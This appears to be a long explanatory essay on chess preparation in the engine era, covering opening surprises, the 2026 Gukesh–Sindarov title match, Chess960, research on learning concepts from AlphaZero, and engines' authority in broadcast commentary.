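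### Title-match files from 15 years ago

In November 2026 the Danish grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen used X to publish 15-year-old opening preparation for a world championship match. The preparation dated from when Anand was world champion, and ChessBase's *Leaked* (2026) reports that even older material then came to light. According to Perpetual Chess' *GM Peter Heine Nielsen Takes us Behind the Scenes*, Nielsen has trained the winner of eight title matches, first Anand and more recently Magnus Carlsen.

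Anand's team worked much as teams do now. *The Anand Files* (Quality Chess) describes the title matches of 2008, 2010 and 2012 from inside the team. The 2010 match against Veselin Topalov was level before the last regular game, which Anand won with Black. Nielsen recounted on Perpetual Chess that two former world champions were among those who helped the team prepare the night before.

The engines have changed far more than the division of labour. In 2011 they still relied on hand-written rules and were better at calculation than at long-term planning. A team with good judgment could find a strong move that the other side's computer undervalued, then save it for the right occasion. Abeln gives an example in *Vishy's December #06*. Anand's team found a novelty, a move new to master play, for the 2012 match against Gelfand, but Anand didn't get to use it until 2013, in a famous win against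 Levon Aronian.

Today any rival's engine would probably list an equally strong move near the top within minutes, which limits how long a team can keep it secret. This presumably explains why Nielsen could publish the old files without hurting anyone. A strange move that the engine ranks fifth or sixth is easier to keep secret, because a rival has to decide to look at it.

The chess journalist Peter Doggers told Bloomberg, in an interview that TechSpot quotes, that players gave up on getting clear advantages from the opening about five years before the interview because this was no longer really possible. They now go for surprises instead, he said: "The computer says it's equality, but ... it's a strange move." That would date the change to around 2020, when Stockfish acquired its neural network.

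Players used surprises long before both sides had the same engine, so the change is one of degree. Vladimir Kramnik took the world title from Kasparov in 2000 with the help of the Berlin Defence, an opening that had gone out of fashion. He drew all four games in which he played it. Anand's pawn sacrifice in 2012 was also a surprise. But in those years a surprise could also bring a lasting advantage that the opponent's engine had missed. A player who chooses a surprise now usually expects the evaluation to be close to zero, or slightly unfavourable, if the opponent replies correctly.

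### Surprises at the 2024 Candidates

The 2024 Candidates Tournament in Toronto made this approach widely known. ChessBase (2024) called the preparation superb and said it used moves ranked below the engine's first choice but almost as strong.

Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, then 18, took a bigger risk. Playing Black against Vidit Gujrathi in the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most thoroughly studied openings, he advanced his f-pawn two squares on move 4. This fights for the centre but weakens the position around Black's king, and engines have long rated it below the standard moves. Peter Leko, a former title challenger who was commentating, had not seen the move in 25 years and was "speechless". Vidit had to play without preparation from the fourth move, and Praggnanandhaa won.

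Suppose that the standard reply leaves Black at +0.30, a normal evaluation in the opening, and that a surprise move leaves Black at +0.60. In games against itself, Stockfish would lose about 12% of the time as Black after the surprise, instead of 3%, and would draw almost all the other games. The position is therefore probably still a draw with perfect play. Between grandmasters, Black's average score would fall from about 44% to 39%, so the surprise helps Black only if the opponent's unfamiliarity with it is worth more than five points in a hundred games.

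Hikaru Nakamura played a less dramatic surprise at the same event. According to TechSpot, he entered a branch of a mainstream opening that was theoretically weaker than the main line but much less studied. The game was drawn, and Doggers used it to illustrate positions that engines rate as equal but people don't yet know.

One win and one draw are too few to show that surprises work, especially since commentators remember the ones that succeed. A 2024 study by Bilalić and colleagues found that elite players had become less precise in recent years. The researchers couldn't explain this, but Anicker thinks players are deliberately leaving well-explored engine lines to confuse their opponents. That would lower their measured precision, because each such surprise counts as a small inaccuracy. But an average doesn't separate deliberate inaccuracies from ordinary mistakes, so a better test would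 be to check whether the decline is concentrated in the opening and whether players made the inaccurate moves quickly.

### What a surprise is worth

The value of a surprise depends on how many opponents are ready for it. Suppose that White scores 55% with a main line against unprepared opponents and 50% against prepared ones. Everyone studies the main line, so 80% of opponents are prepared. White's average score is

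0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 50% = 51%

A dubious surprise scores 58% against unprepared opponents, because they use up time and go wrong, but only 46% against prepared ones. If 10% of opponents are prepared, White averages

0.9 × 58% + 0.1 × 46% = 56.8%

The surprise is almost six points better than the main line, although it is the worse move. Then other players see the game, put the position into their engines and write down the answer. Once 80% of opponents are prepared, the surprise averages 0.2 × 58% + 0.8 × 46%, or 48.4%, and White would do better to return to the main line.

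| Share of opponents prepared for the line | Main line | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| 80% | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The main line will keep scoring about 51%, since players are not going to forget it. The surprise line scores higher than that until 58% of opponents are prepared for it. A surprise line can therefore be worth playing even after it has appeared in a few games, if the opponent may not have noticed them.

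If White plays the surprise twice in a match and the opponent has studied it by the second game, White averages at most 52.4% over the two games (56.8% in the first and 48% in the second, if the opponent has an 83% chance of remembering the answer).

If the opponent has a perfect memory, the average drops to 51.4%. Playing the surprise once and then returning to the main line averages 53.9%, and playing two different surprises averages 56.8%. So a team now needs many usable ideas more than one very deep one. If White has ten surprises ready and the opponent has time to study only one, the chance that the opponent is prepared is the 10% assumed above.

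A surprise can also help White in games where White plays the main line. Suppose that Black knows both lines but has time to revise only one before the game. If White always plays the same line, Black will revise that one and hold White to 50% in the main line or 46% in the surprise. White does best by choosing unpredictably, playing the main line in 12 games out of 17 and the surprise in the other five. White then averages 52.4% whichever line Black revises. White's results in the main line improve because Black will sometimes have revised the surprise instead.

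All these percentages are assumptions, and the 58% is the most doubtful. Nobody has measured how much grandmasters lose when they face an unfamiliar but sound move. Park's opening skews don't measure this either, because they come from online games and mix players who know a position with players who don't. But the argument also works with a lower figure. If 10% of opponents are prepared, the surprise matches the main line when it scores 51.6% against the rest.

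### When the player forgets or doesn't understand

The calculation also assumes that White remembers the analysis. Speelman considers remembering analysis one of the main problems for a player alone at the board. Suppose that White scores only 40% after forgetting how the surprise continues. The surprise is better than the main line only if White remembers it in at least about two games out of three. A line that looks excellent in preparation may therefore be a bad choice for a player who learned it the night before along with thirty others.

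Memorizing the prepared moves isn't enough either, because the opponent can deviate from them at any point. Jan Gustafsson, a German grandmaster and trainer, calls uncritical use of the engine "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays its first choice. According to TechSpot, a player who prepares this way looks strong while the opponent follows the prepared moves, but may lose after a deviation without understanding why.

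An engine's evaluation of a move depends on the moves it calculates will follow. It may recommend a pawn advance on move 14 only because the advance makes a sacrifice possible on move 19. A player who has memorised the advance but not its purpose has no problem as long as the opponent plays the expected moves. If the opponent deviates on move 16, the sacrifice may no longer work, and the advanced pawn may be weak. The player then has to find a new plan without the engine, which would find one immediately.

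Anicker, who studied 271 hours of commentary on top tournaments, reports that players often make mistakes soon after an opponent leaves the prepared line. A commentator on the 2024 title match called the gap between computer preparation and the player's own understanding "terrible" and blamed the engine's strength: "your assistant, the computer, is far, far too strong for you". This evidence comes from commentary rather than measurement, and some of these mistakes would have happened in any unfamiliar position. A proper test would compare players who have just left their own preparation with players who reached similar positions without preparation.

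It therefore matters how playable the position is where the file ends. Suppose one line ends at +0.60, but White must then find four difficult moves to keep the advantage and has an 80% chance of finding each. White finds all four 41% of the time. If a miss leads to −0.50, White's expected score by the grandmaster curve is about 0.41 × 61% + 0.59 × 41%, or 49%. Another line ends at only +0.20, but White's next moves are natural, so White can expect about 54%. The second line is the better preparation despite its lower evaluation.

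Carlsen often prepares this way. According to Speelman, he aims only for a playable position from which to fight, which leaves him less to remember. Preparing a surprise with computer analysis can be frustrating even when it works. In the fifth round of the 2024 Candidates, Praggnanandhaa surprised Ian Nepomniachtchi with computer analysis and got a promising position. Speelman compares a player in this situation to a centaur, half human and half machine. Nepomniachtchi kept finding ways to resist until Praggnanandhaa's analysis ran out, and the game ended in a draw.

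### The openings of the 2026 title match

The match between the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, and Sindarov began near Geneva on 24 November 2026. Both players have had months to prepare and can afford good help, so it is a demanding test of these methods. Four of the first ten games show quite different uses of the opening:

| Game | White | Opening | Notable choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
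| 1 | Sindarov | Berlin Defence | White gives a fairly rare rook check after the early exchange of queens | Draw |
| 4 | Gukesh | Petrov's Defence | White advances the d-pawn on move 3 | Draw |
| 9 | Sindarov | Modern Defence | Black avoids the more solid main openings | Draw |
| 10 | Gukesh | Petrov's Defence | White plays a new queen move on move 8 | Draw |

In the first game, both players accepted a line with a reputation for draws. Sindarov said afterwards that a solid opening had suited him for a first game in a world championship match. By game 9, Gukesh was two points behind and needed to win. He chose the Modern Defence, in which Black lets White occupy the centre with pawns. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) explains this choice as an attempt to create winning chances with Black. The game was the most error-ridden of the match up to that point, and Sindarov had the better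 chances.

Game 10, on 6 December, shows how soon a player who prepares a surprise can be surprised himself. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) describes Gukesh's queen move on move 8 as new at master level and as a way around a large body of theory. Two moves later, Sindarov played a modest rook move that Gukesh had evidently not expected. Gukesh thought for more than twenty minutes, about seven times the average of three minutes a move that the time limit allows up to move 40.

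From there the players largely had to find their own moves. On move 16 Sindarov made a questionable bishop move, and after about another twenty minutes Gukesh replied with a strong exchange sacrifice, giving up a rook for a minor piece. Sindarov admitted he had misjudged it. On move 25 Gukesh could have gained his largest advantage of the match by advancing the a-pawn, but he missed the move. Sindarov later stood slightly better, and the game ended in a draw on move 43. The time spent on earlier moves may have contributed to Gukesh's mistake, though he could have missed the pawn move even with more time.

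ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026) reports that Sindarov leads the match 6–4 with four games left, so he needs one and a half more points to take the title. Opening surprises don't explain that lead very well. Game 5, which first put Sindarov ahead, was decided by an exchange of queens on move 31, long after the opening. In game 10, preparation influenced the kind of position the players reached and how much time they had left, but both later had chances that didn't come from their prepared files.

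### Chess960 as a remedy

Chess960 draws the starting arrangement of the pieces at random from 960 possibilities, so neither player can rely on memorised openings. This limits preparation much more than a surprise on move 8 does. Carlsen promotes it under the name Freestyle Chess, which is unrelated to the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, where people could consult engines during the game.

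Supporters of Chess960 can point to the 2018 title match between Carlsen and Caruana. All 12 regular games ended in draws after more than 50 hours of play, and faster games decided the title. TechSpot reports that top players often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both know to be equal. In Chess960 they have to think from the first move. They also make more mistakes, which Anicker lists among the reasons organisers expect Chess960 to be more entertaining.

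The random draw removes most preparation because there are 960 possible arrangements. A player who spent one working day on each would need nearly four years to cover them all. A player who has prepared 50 of them has about a 5% chance of getting one in a given game. Players can still use engines to learn how to handle unfamiliar positions in general, but that is closer to what most people mean by chess skill.

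One reply is that preparation is a skill too. Defector argues that an opening battle takes creativity, strategic planning and an understanding of why the moves in the file are good, as well as memorisation. Gukesh's new queen move came from such work and would have been worthless in Chess960. Players and spectators would also be less able to use their knowledge of the traditional openings to follow a game. Carlsen sees Chess960 as an improvement, but this is a matter of taste, and someone who values a contest of analysis before the game will see it as a loss.

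Fairness is a more technical objection. In Barthelemy's analysis, White's average advantage across the arrangements was slightly larger than in the usual arrangement, but by the grandmaster curve the difference is only about one point in a hundred games. Some arrangements are less balanced, and in some the early moves are considerably harder for one side. Organisers can deal with this by having opponents play each arrangement twice, once with each colour, although that doubles the number of games.

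Others may doubt that traditional chess needs a remedy. The current match has had two decisive games out of ten, and at least two of the draws were full of missed chances. This weakens the claim that preparation has killed classical chess, but neither this match nor the 2018 match is enough to settle the question. Gukesh has also had to take risks since falling behind. Faster games are another option, and Carlsen has turned to those too. Both players make more errors in them, so a small advantage from the opening matters less.

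A milder change would be to keep the usual starting position and draw the first few moves at random. Top-level checkers has long done this, using a list of approved three-move openings. Chess players could still prepare every opening on such a list, but they would have less time for each one and could no longer steer towards a favourite line.

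## Learning chess from a machine that gives no reasons

When an engine recommends a pawn advance, it displays a number and a sequence of moves but no explanation. A player who wants to learn from the advance, not just memorise it, may want any of three things. The first is the computation that produced the recommendation. The second is a reason that makes sense to a person, such as "the pawn takes a square away from the king". The third is a pattern to reuse. A player who has seen the same kind of advance succeed in twenty games can try it in similar positions, even without knowing why it works.

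Stockfish's code is free, and anyone can record the positions it searches. But a person who looked at one position every second, day and night, would need 20 years to get through the 640 million in a 50-ply search. The neural network also scores each position using arithmetic that contains no chess terms. The hand-written evaluations of older engines were a little easier to follow.

A human reason for an engine's move is short enough to remember, but it may have nothing to do with how the engine chose the move. Ciancarini and Pareschi make this point about language models, which can now write fluent explanations of chess moves. An explanation can be plausible but wrong, or right about the position but unrelated to how the move was chosen. A player only needs the reason to be true of the position. One way to test it is to change the feature it mentions and run the engine again. For example,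 if a pawn advance is explained by the enemy king's position but is still the best move with the king on the other side of the board, the king's position was not the reason.

People can't always give reasons either. Anicker quotes a commentator on the 2024 title match who said of some weak squares, "I cannot explain but still they're quite ugly".

### What players took from engines

Players' own accounts support the idea that they settled for reasons and patterns, but not that they first tried and failed to understand the engine's reasoning. Several of these accounts appeared in The New Atlantis magazine in 2019. Kasparov recalled that the engines of the early 1990s played "ugly and inhuman" chess and were not much use for serious training. Judit Polgár, who reached eighth place in the world in 2005, said that by the early 2000s a player who didn't use an engine would fall behind. This was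 a struggle for her because the computer often showed that her ideas were creative but not good.

Polgár was describing a verdict, which is none of the three things above. A player can drop an unsound idea without learning why it fails. The two later accounts describe patterns learned from engine games. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said that players now considered moves that seemed far-fetched, because engines had shown that such moves could pay off much later. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had learned a reason as well as a pattern. He said he had learned from AlphaZero's games that a sacrifice can bring a long-term positional advantage and not just an immediate tactical one.

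Dirk Jan ten Geuzendam, the editor of the magazine New in Chess, said people were now trying to follow the computers' thought process. Players could follow only the moves, though his description sounds like the first of the three. Hassabis admitted that even AlphaZero's developers didn't know how it weighed a rook against a knight. So the accounts suggest a shift from verdicts towards patterns, mostly around 2018 and 2019. They come from a few prominent people when AlphaZero was exciting news, and less famous players may have learned from engines this way much earlier.

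### The march of the rook's pawn

AlphaZero played a 100-game match against Stockfish in 2017, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. In a later 1,000-game match, it won 155 and lost 6. DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. In *Game Changer* (2019), Sadler and Regan sorted the games by theme, with a chapter on attacking the king by advancing the rook's pawn, the pawn on the edge of the board. Sadler, an English grandmaster, compared playing through the games to finding hundreds of unpublished ideas in the lost notebooks of a great attacking player such as Alexander Alekhine.

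Attackers have long advanced the h-pawn to exchange it and open a line for the rook. AlphaZero's games drew attention to another use, in which the pawn advances to the sixth rank and stays there. New in Chess gives a model game in which White pushes the h-pawn on moves 17, 18 and 19, although the queens are already off the board. On h6 the pawn attacks Black's bishop on g7, in front of the castled king. If the bishop retreats to the corner, White's pawns on h6 and e5 guard the only two squares it could move to next. The king can't move either, because its own pieces occupy every square around it except g7, which the h-pawn guards. White hasn't won any material yet, but for now Black is effectively playing without a bishop and has to watch for checkmate on the back rank.

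That is a reason a person can understand and use to tell when the advance should fail. Without a white pawn on e5, the bishop could leave the corner through f6, and the pawn on h6 might become weak. A player who has learned only to push the h-pawn will not notice the difference.

Carlsen is the best-known player to take up the idea. In June 2019 he called AlphaZero his hero and said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". New in Chess cites his successful pawn sacrifices at a tournament in Shamkir that year, and games at Norway Chess where he pushed his h-pawn at the opponent's king. But it reports that he also credited the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov, so some of the inspiration may have come from a person. In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, Doknjas writes that the influence of neural engines on middlegame ideas is clearest among top grandmasters, who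 get ideas by working with the engines.

All this evidence comes from selected games. A proper test would count how often the pawn reached the fifth or sixth rank in master games before and after December 2017. It would compare games within the same openings, because a change in which openings are popular could also produce more pawn advances. Elite players still advance the pawn, as Sindarov did with his h-pawn in the fifth game of the 2026 title match, but we can't tell from a single game where a player learned an idea.

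### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers have also tried to learn from AlphaZero's network instead of from its games. ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know* compares this with the work of the psychologist Adrian de Groot, who asked world-class players to explain their thinking. AlphaZero can't explain its moves, but researchers can record its internal workings in full over hundreds of thousands of games.

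McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero's network had developed concepts that people already use. The usual tool is a probe. Researchers feed positions into a network and record its activations, the numbers its internal units produce. They then fit a simple formula that uses those numbers to predict a human concept, such as the balance of material. If the formula also works for new positions, the network contains information about the concept.

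McGrath and colleagues found many such concepts, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games and its network contained none of these concepts at the start. They also traced the order in which the concepts appeared. AlphaZero's grasp of material improved rapidly around 32,000 training steps, about when its opening play began to develop. According to *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, AlphaZero's internal assessment of material at first moved closer to that of Stockfish 8, an engine with hand-written rules, and later moved away from it.

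A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. More recent work suggests that familiar concepts cover only part of what a strong network computes. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The researchers think the deeper layers represent chess in a way that is alien to people. Those layers may also have discarded information that was no longer needed, or they may hold it in a form that the test couldn't detect.

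### Teaching new concepts to four grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that people have already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, since the ideas involved were probably ones it had learned late. In each position AlphaZero's search produces a line it prefers and others it rejects. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step:

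v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Here z stands for the activations, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 in the preferred line and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 in the rejected one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 would give scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so the first activation might represent something the preferred line achieves. One of the real layers has 16,384 activations. Each solution is a candidate concept, and the method favours solutions in which most weights are zero.

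Most candidates were useless or fitted only a single position. To filter them, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept a concept if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could, which left about 17 of every thousand candidates.

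The researchers compared the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games, as evidence that AlphaZero knows things people don't. In a layer of 16,384 numbers, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The extra 5% may reflect new knowledge, but it could also mean that AlphaZero reaches different kinds of positions. The positions themselves, before the network processed them, varied in almost the same number of directions (728 and 730), which partly answers that objection.

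The grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts, so they could learn only from the examples.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
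| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. That would put the average gain less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven. A cruder check ignores the size of the changes: if gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is modest, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

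The more serious problem is that the cause of the improvement is unclear. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster may simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. When they taught the early version of AlphaZero, they controlled for general learning by also training it on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. If another group had studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves from unrelated positions and improved less, it would be much clearer that the first group had learned the concepts.

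One of the puzzles shows how hard it is to say what a concept is. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, so that Black would drive it away with the h-pawn, then retreated it to e3. The position is the same except that Black's pawn stands on h6 instead of h7. Four moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it is on h7.

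A blogger on Lichess points out that grandmasters already know how to provoke a weakness. They may have missed the move because they didn't calculate as far as the queen sacrifice, in which case they lacked calculating ability, not a concept. This is a good explanation for the low initial scores, but it doesn't explain why the scores rose. A few dozen puzzles wouldn't improve anyone's calculation much, unless the players learned from them which odd moves were worth calculating, and helping players choose those moves is arguably the purpose of a chess concept.

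The grandmasters received at most the third of the three things a player may want. The researchers could describe the concepts only roughly. They summarised one as manoeuvres that span the whole board, based on a puzzle in which AlphaZero breaks off a promising attack on the king to regroup its pieces on the other side. They warned that such labels oversimplify. They also did not test whether the grandmasters remembered the concepts months later or used them in games.

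### Better moves over 125 years

If players learn from engines, their moves should have improved. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, examined professional games from 1890 to 2014. They analysed more than 1.6 million moves from over 24,000 games, according to the journal's press release on Scimex. The quality of play rose over the whole period. Individual players improved until about age 35 and then levelled off, according to ChessBase's *Chess and scientific research*.

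The study attributes the long-run change to a cohort effect, in which each generation plays better than the previous one did at the same age, rather than a period effect, in which players of all ages improve in the same years. Engines would have produced a period effect if they had helped everyone as soon as they became available. Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the gains become faster for players born after about 1980, who were still learning when strong engines reached ordinary homes.

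This fits the idea that people learn most from engines when they are young. But the same generation grew up with game databases and the internet too, and could find strong opponents without leaving home. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that greater experience is the explanation, possibly from digital training in general. Play had also been improving since 1890, long before anyone had an engine. And because a player's birth year is always the year of the game minus the player's age, no data can fully separate the effects of age, period and cohort without further assumptions.

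### Practice against early chess computers

A better way to isolate the effect of machines is to compare players who had access to them with players who didn't. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) does this for the first chess computers, which spread at different times in different places. Its data cover more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. Players in West Germany, who could buy chess computers in the 1980s, improved more than players in the Soviet Union, who mostly couldn't.

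Comparing countries avoids the obvious problem that ambitious players are more likely to buy a computer. But the two countries differed in many other ways, and anything else that helped West German players or held back Soviet ones in those years would look like an effect of computers. The researchers attribute the benefit to machines replacing human training partners, who were scarce. This is plausible, since a computer is always available for a game. Only players weaker than their machines benefited, so the effect can't explain improvements among the world's best players at that time.

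Gaessler and Piezunka also found that computers were an imperfect substitute for human partners. People who trained with computers did not encounter typical human mistakes, so they did not learn to exploit them. A trap that would catch most people may never work against a machine, so a player who practises only with machines will stop setting it. Another possible explanation is that computer practice led people to choose quieter positions, in which opponents make fewer mistakes. In INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers recommend combining machine training with human partners. Today's models that imitate human moves might supply some of the missing mistakes.

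### The best players since 1985

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, followed the top 20 players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. They compared 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents with Stockfish's choices. They used only games at slow time controls and left out the first ten moves and everything after move 60.

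The young players improved suddenly around 1999, when many homes had a computer and an internet connection. The top 20 improved gradually, and the share of their moves that matched the engine's choice rose by only around 2% between 1995 and 2010, compared with over 8% in the data of Strittmatter and colleagues. Bilalić and colleagues think the difference may arise because the earlier study covered only world champions and their opponents, so a few exceptional players could have strongly influenced its results.

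Over the 37 years, the accuracy of the top 20 had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine. This is limited evidence, because any two things that rise over the same period will be correlated. The jump among the young players is more informative, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't separate the effect of engines from the effects of databases and online play. The number of ambitious juniors may also have grown, which would raise the level of the best 20 even if nobody trained any better.

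Chess players did not visibly improve after AlphaZero and its successors appeared. Carlsen went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020, during and after his change of style, but his moves were most accurate around 2012 and 2013. Go players, however, improved quickly once a free engine of the new type appeared in 2017. Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment in South Korea, where professionals doing military service had no access to the engine and did not improve significantly, while others did. Go players probably gained more than chess players because Go programs had previously been much weaker than the best people, whereas chess players had already had superhuman engines for a decade. The new chess engines could still offer new ideas, but playing differently doesn't necessarily mean making fewer mistakes.

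In 2020 and 2021, the moves of the top players and the juniors became less accurate. Bilalić and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither. Faster time controls had become common, which may have left players less time for difficult decisions. During the pandemic, people also played many tournaments online from home. The drop covers only two years, and their method for detecting lasting changes did not flag it.

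Anicker's explanation, that players were deliberately leaving the engine's main lines to surprise their opponents, faces a difficulty here. Because the study ignores the first ten moves, a dubious surprise on move 4 or move 8 doesn't count as an inaccuracy at all. It can still lower the average indirectly, because both players then have to think for themselves sooner. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, so that 30 of them count, and a player matches the engine on 95% of memorised moves and 55% of the others. If the player's memory lasts until move 18, the overall figure is

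(8 × 95% + 22 × 55%) / 30 = 65.7%

If a surprise means that it lasts only until move 12, the figure is

(2 × 95% + 28 × 55%) / 30 = 57.7%

The player seems to have become 8 points worse without playing any worse at the board. Conversely, as players memorised longer lines in the 1990s and 2000s, their measured accuracy would have risen even if their understanding had stayed the same. Researchers with clock times could largely remove this effect by starting the count at each player's first long think instead of at move 11.

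## Who decides what counts as a good move

The studies of moves since 1890 and of the top players since 1985 both judged a move by comparing it with an engine's choice. Commentators and spectators now judge moves in much the same way. Anicker, the sociologist who studied chess commentary, argues that people have handed this judgement over to engines completely.

The study covers five world championship matches and six Candidates tournaments between 2013 and 2024. Anicker had 14 hours of commentary from 2013 and picked four or five videos at random from each of the other events. This gave 271 hours of transcribed video, or 2.2 million words. Software then listed the words that typically appear with keywords such as "engine", "computer" and "human", and Anicker used these lists to find passages to read closely.

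### Weak and strong agents

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of agent. A weak agent is anything that people treat as having beliefs and plans, whether or not it really has them. Someone who plays against a computer and thinks "it wants my bishop" is treating it as a weak agent, which is usually the easiest way to predict its next move. A strong agent also decides what counts as a good contribution to a field and who is competent in it. Anicker gives art as an example of a field where people still have this power, since artists, critics and collectors decide what counts as art.

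The commentators plainly treat engines as weak agents. The table gives Anicker's counts, with the average time between occurrences:

| Wording | Occurrences | One every |
|---|---|---|
| The engine or computer "says" | 158 | 1.7 hours |
| The engine or computer "thinks", "likes", "wants" or "believes" | 47 | 6 hours |
| A move is good "practically speaking" | 24 | 11 hours |
| A move is good "from a human point of view" | 5 | 54 hours |

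The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also say that a clock "says" half past four without thinking the clock has opinions. The verbs in the second row describe a state of mind, but they are much rarer. Anicker found this kind of language throughout the corpus, so it can't show that the status of engines changed.

According to Anicker, that change came after AlphaZero, when engines overtook people in long-term planning and intuitive judgement as well as calculation. In 1997 Kasparov suspected that a strong player had secretly helped Deep Blue. He never proved it, but the accusation was plausible because a grandmaster's intuition could still have improved the machine's play. By 2023 the German grandmaster Vincent Keymer was saying that players could no longer correct engines.

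The last two rows of the table are Anicker's evidence that commentators accept this authority. If the engine rates a move highly, a commentator can call it good without qualification. If it doesn't, a commentator who wants to praise the move adds that it is good "practically speaking" or "from a human point of view". This difference does suggest that "good" has come to mean "good according to the engine" unless someone says otherwise.

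The counts are small, however, and Anicker doesn't break them down by year. Masters talked about practical chances long before they had computers, so the phrases support the argument only if they became more common after 2017. Counting exact phrases also misses equivalent remarks, such as "this is hard for Black to play", which are probably much more frequent.

Anicker adds that chess used to have rival schools with different principles of good play, whereas now there is only one, with engines as the teachers. But a commentator at the 2024 Candidates said that an unfamiliar move isn't necessarily wrong, and that players have "the silicon overlords" to thank for many new ways to play. A master who would once have dismissed an odd pawn move on principle now waits to see the evaluation. Engines have replaced the old schools as the authority on good play, but they have also shown that some of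 those schools' prohibitions were mistaken.

### From engine-free commentary to the evaluation bar

The commentators at the 2013 world championship match worked without an engine. They said on air that they wanted to reach the average player and give "the human perspective". This was awkward because any viewer with an engine at home could see immediately when they had misjudged a position. But Anicker writes that when coverage did show the engine's moves, it tended to become a test of whether the players could find the right move.

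The 2014 match introduced a compromise that became standard. A bar beside the board shows how far the engine favours one side, but commentators and viewers can't see which moves it recommends. If the bar drops after a rook move, the commentators know the move was a mistake but have to work out why. Anicker regards the result as a joint product of person and machine. He reports that commentators usually start from the bar and quickly withdraw or soften an opinion when it conflicts with the bar. A count of how often they do this would have been better evidence of the engine's authority than any of the phrases in the table.

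The bar also lets a beginner see who is better as quickly as a grandmaster can. Presenters who aren't especially strong players can build a good story around the evaluation, and Anicker thinks this has helped chess attract a larger audience and more money. The bar has somewhat reduced grandmasters' authority, but many earn more than before.

Chess officials now use the evaluation bar to tell readers what happened. FIDE's *GCL 2025 Day 1* (2025), a report on a match in a team league, notes that after half an hour "the evaluation bars pointed in Triveni's favor". Then one of Triveni's players, Alexandra Kosteniuk, got down to two minutes against her opponent's eight, and her position collapsed. Triveni still won the match, but the bars had not shown that the first loss was coming because they don't account for the clock.

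Not all viewers want an evaluation bar. *The Great Eval Bar Debate*, by the blogger saychessclassical, describes how debate over whether broadcasts should show one dominated chess Twitter during a Candidates tournament. One commenter on the post fondly recalled Judit Polgár and Peter Leko commentating without a bar and explaining elite players' thinking in terms a 1500-rated player could follow. Another pointed out that the disagreement matters much less if there can be more than one broadcast. That seems right, since people who want a lesson and people who want to know the score can watch different channels.

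An evaluation bar can make the players look worse than they are. In the earlier example of five only moves, it would stay in the middle while Black found the first four, then swing sharply toward White when Black missed the fifth. Viewers would see the blunder but not that Black had the harder task all along. Commentators can point this out if they don't assume a level bar means nothing is happening.

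Spectators value more than correctness in a game. ChessBase called the error-ridden ninth game of the 2026 title match the most enthralling so far. According to Lichess, Gukesh had a slight edge at times but was close to losing when Sindarov blundered on move 32. Some organisers now try to bring out this human side by displaying players' heart rates. Others provide a booth where players can go during the game to tell viewers what they think of the position, which is interesting even when the evaluation bar shows that they are wrong.

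### How accuracy scores work

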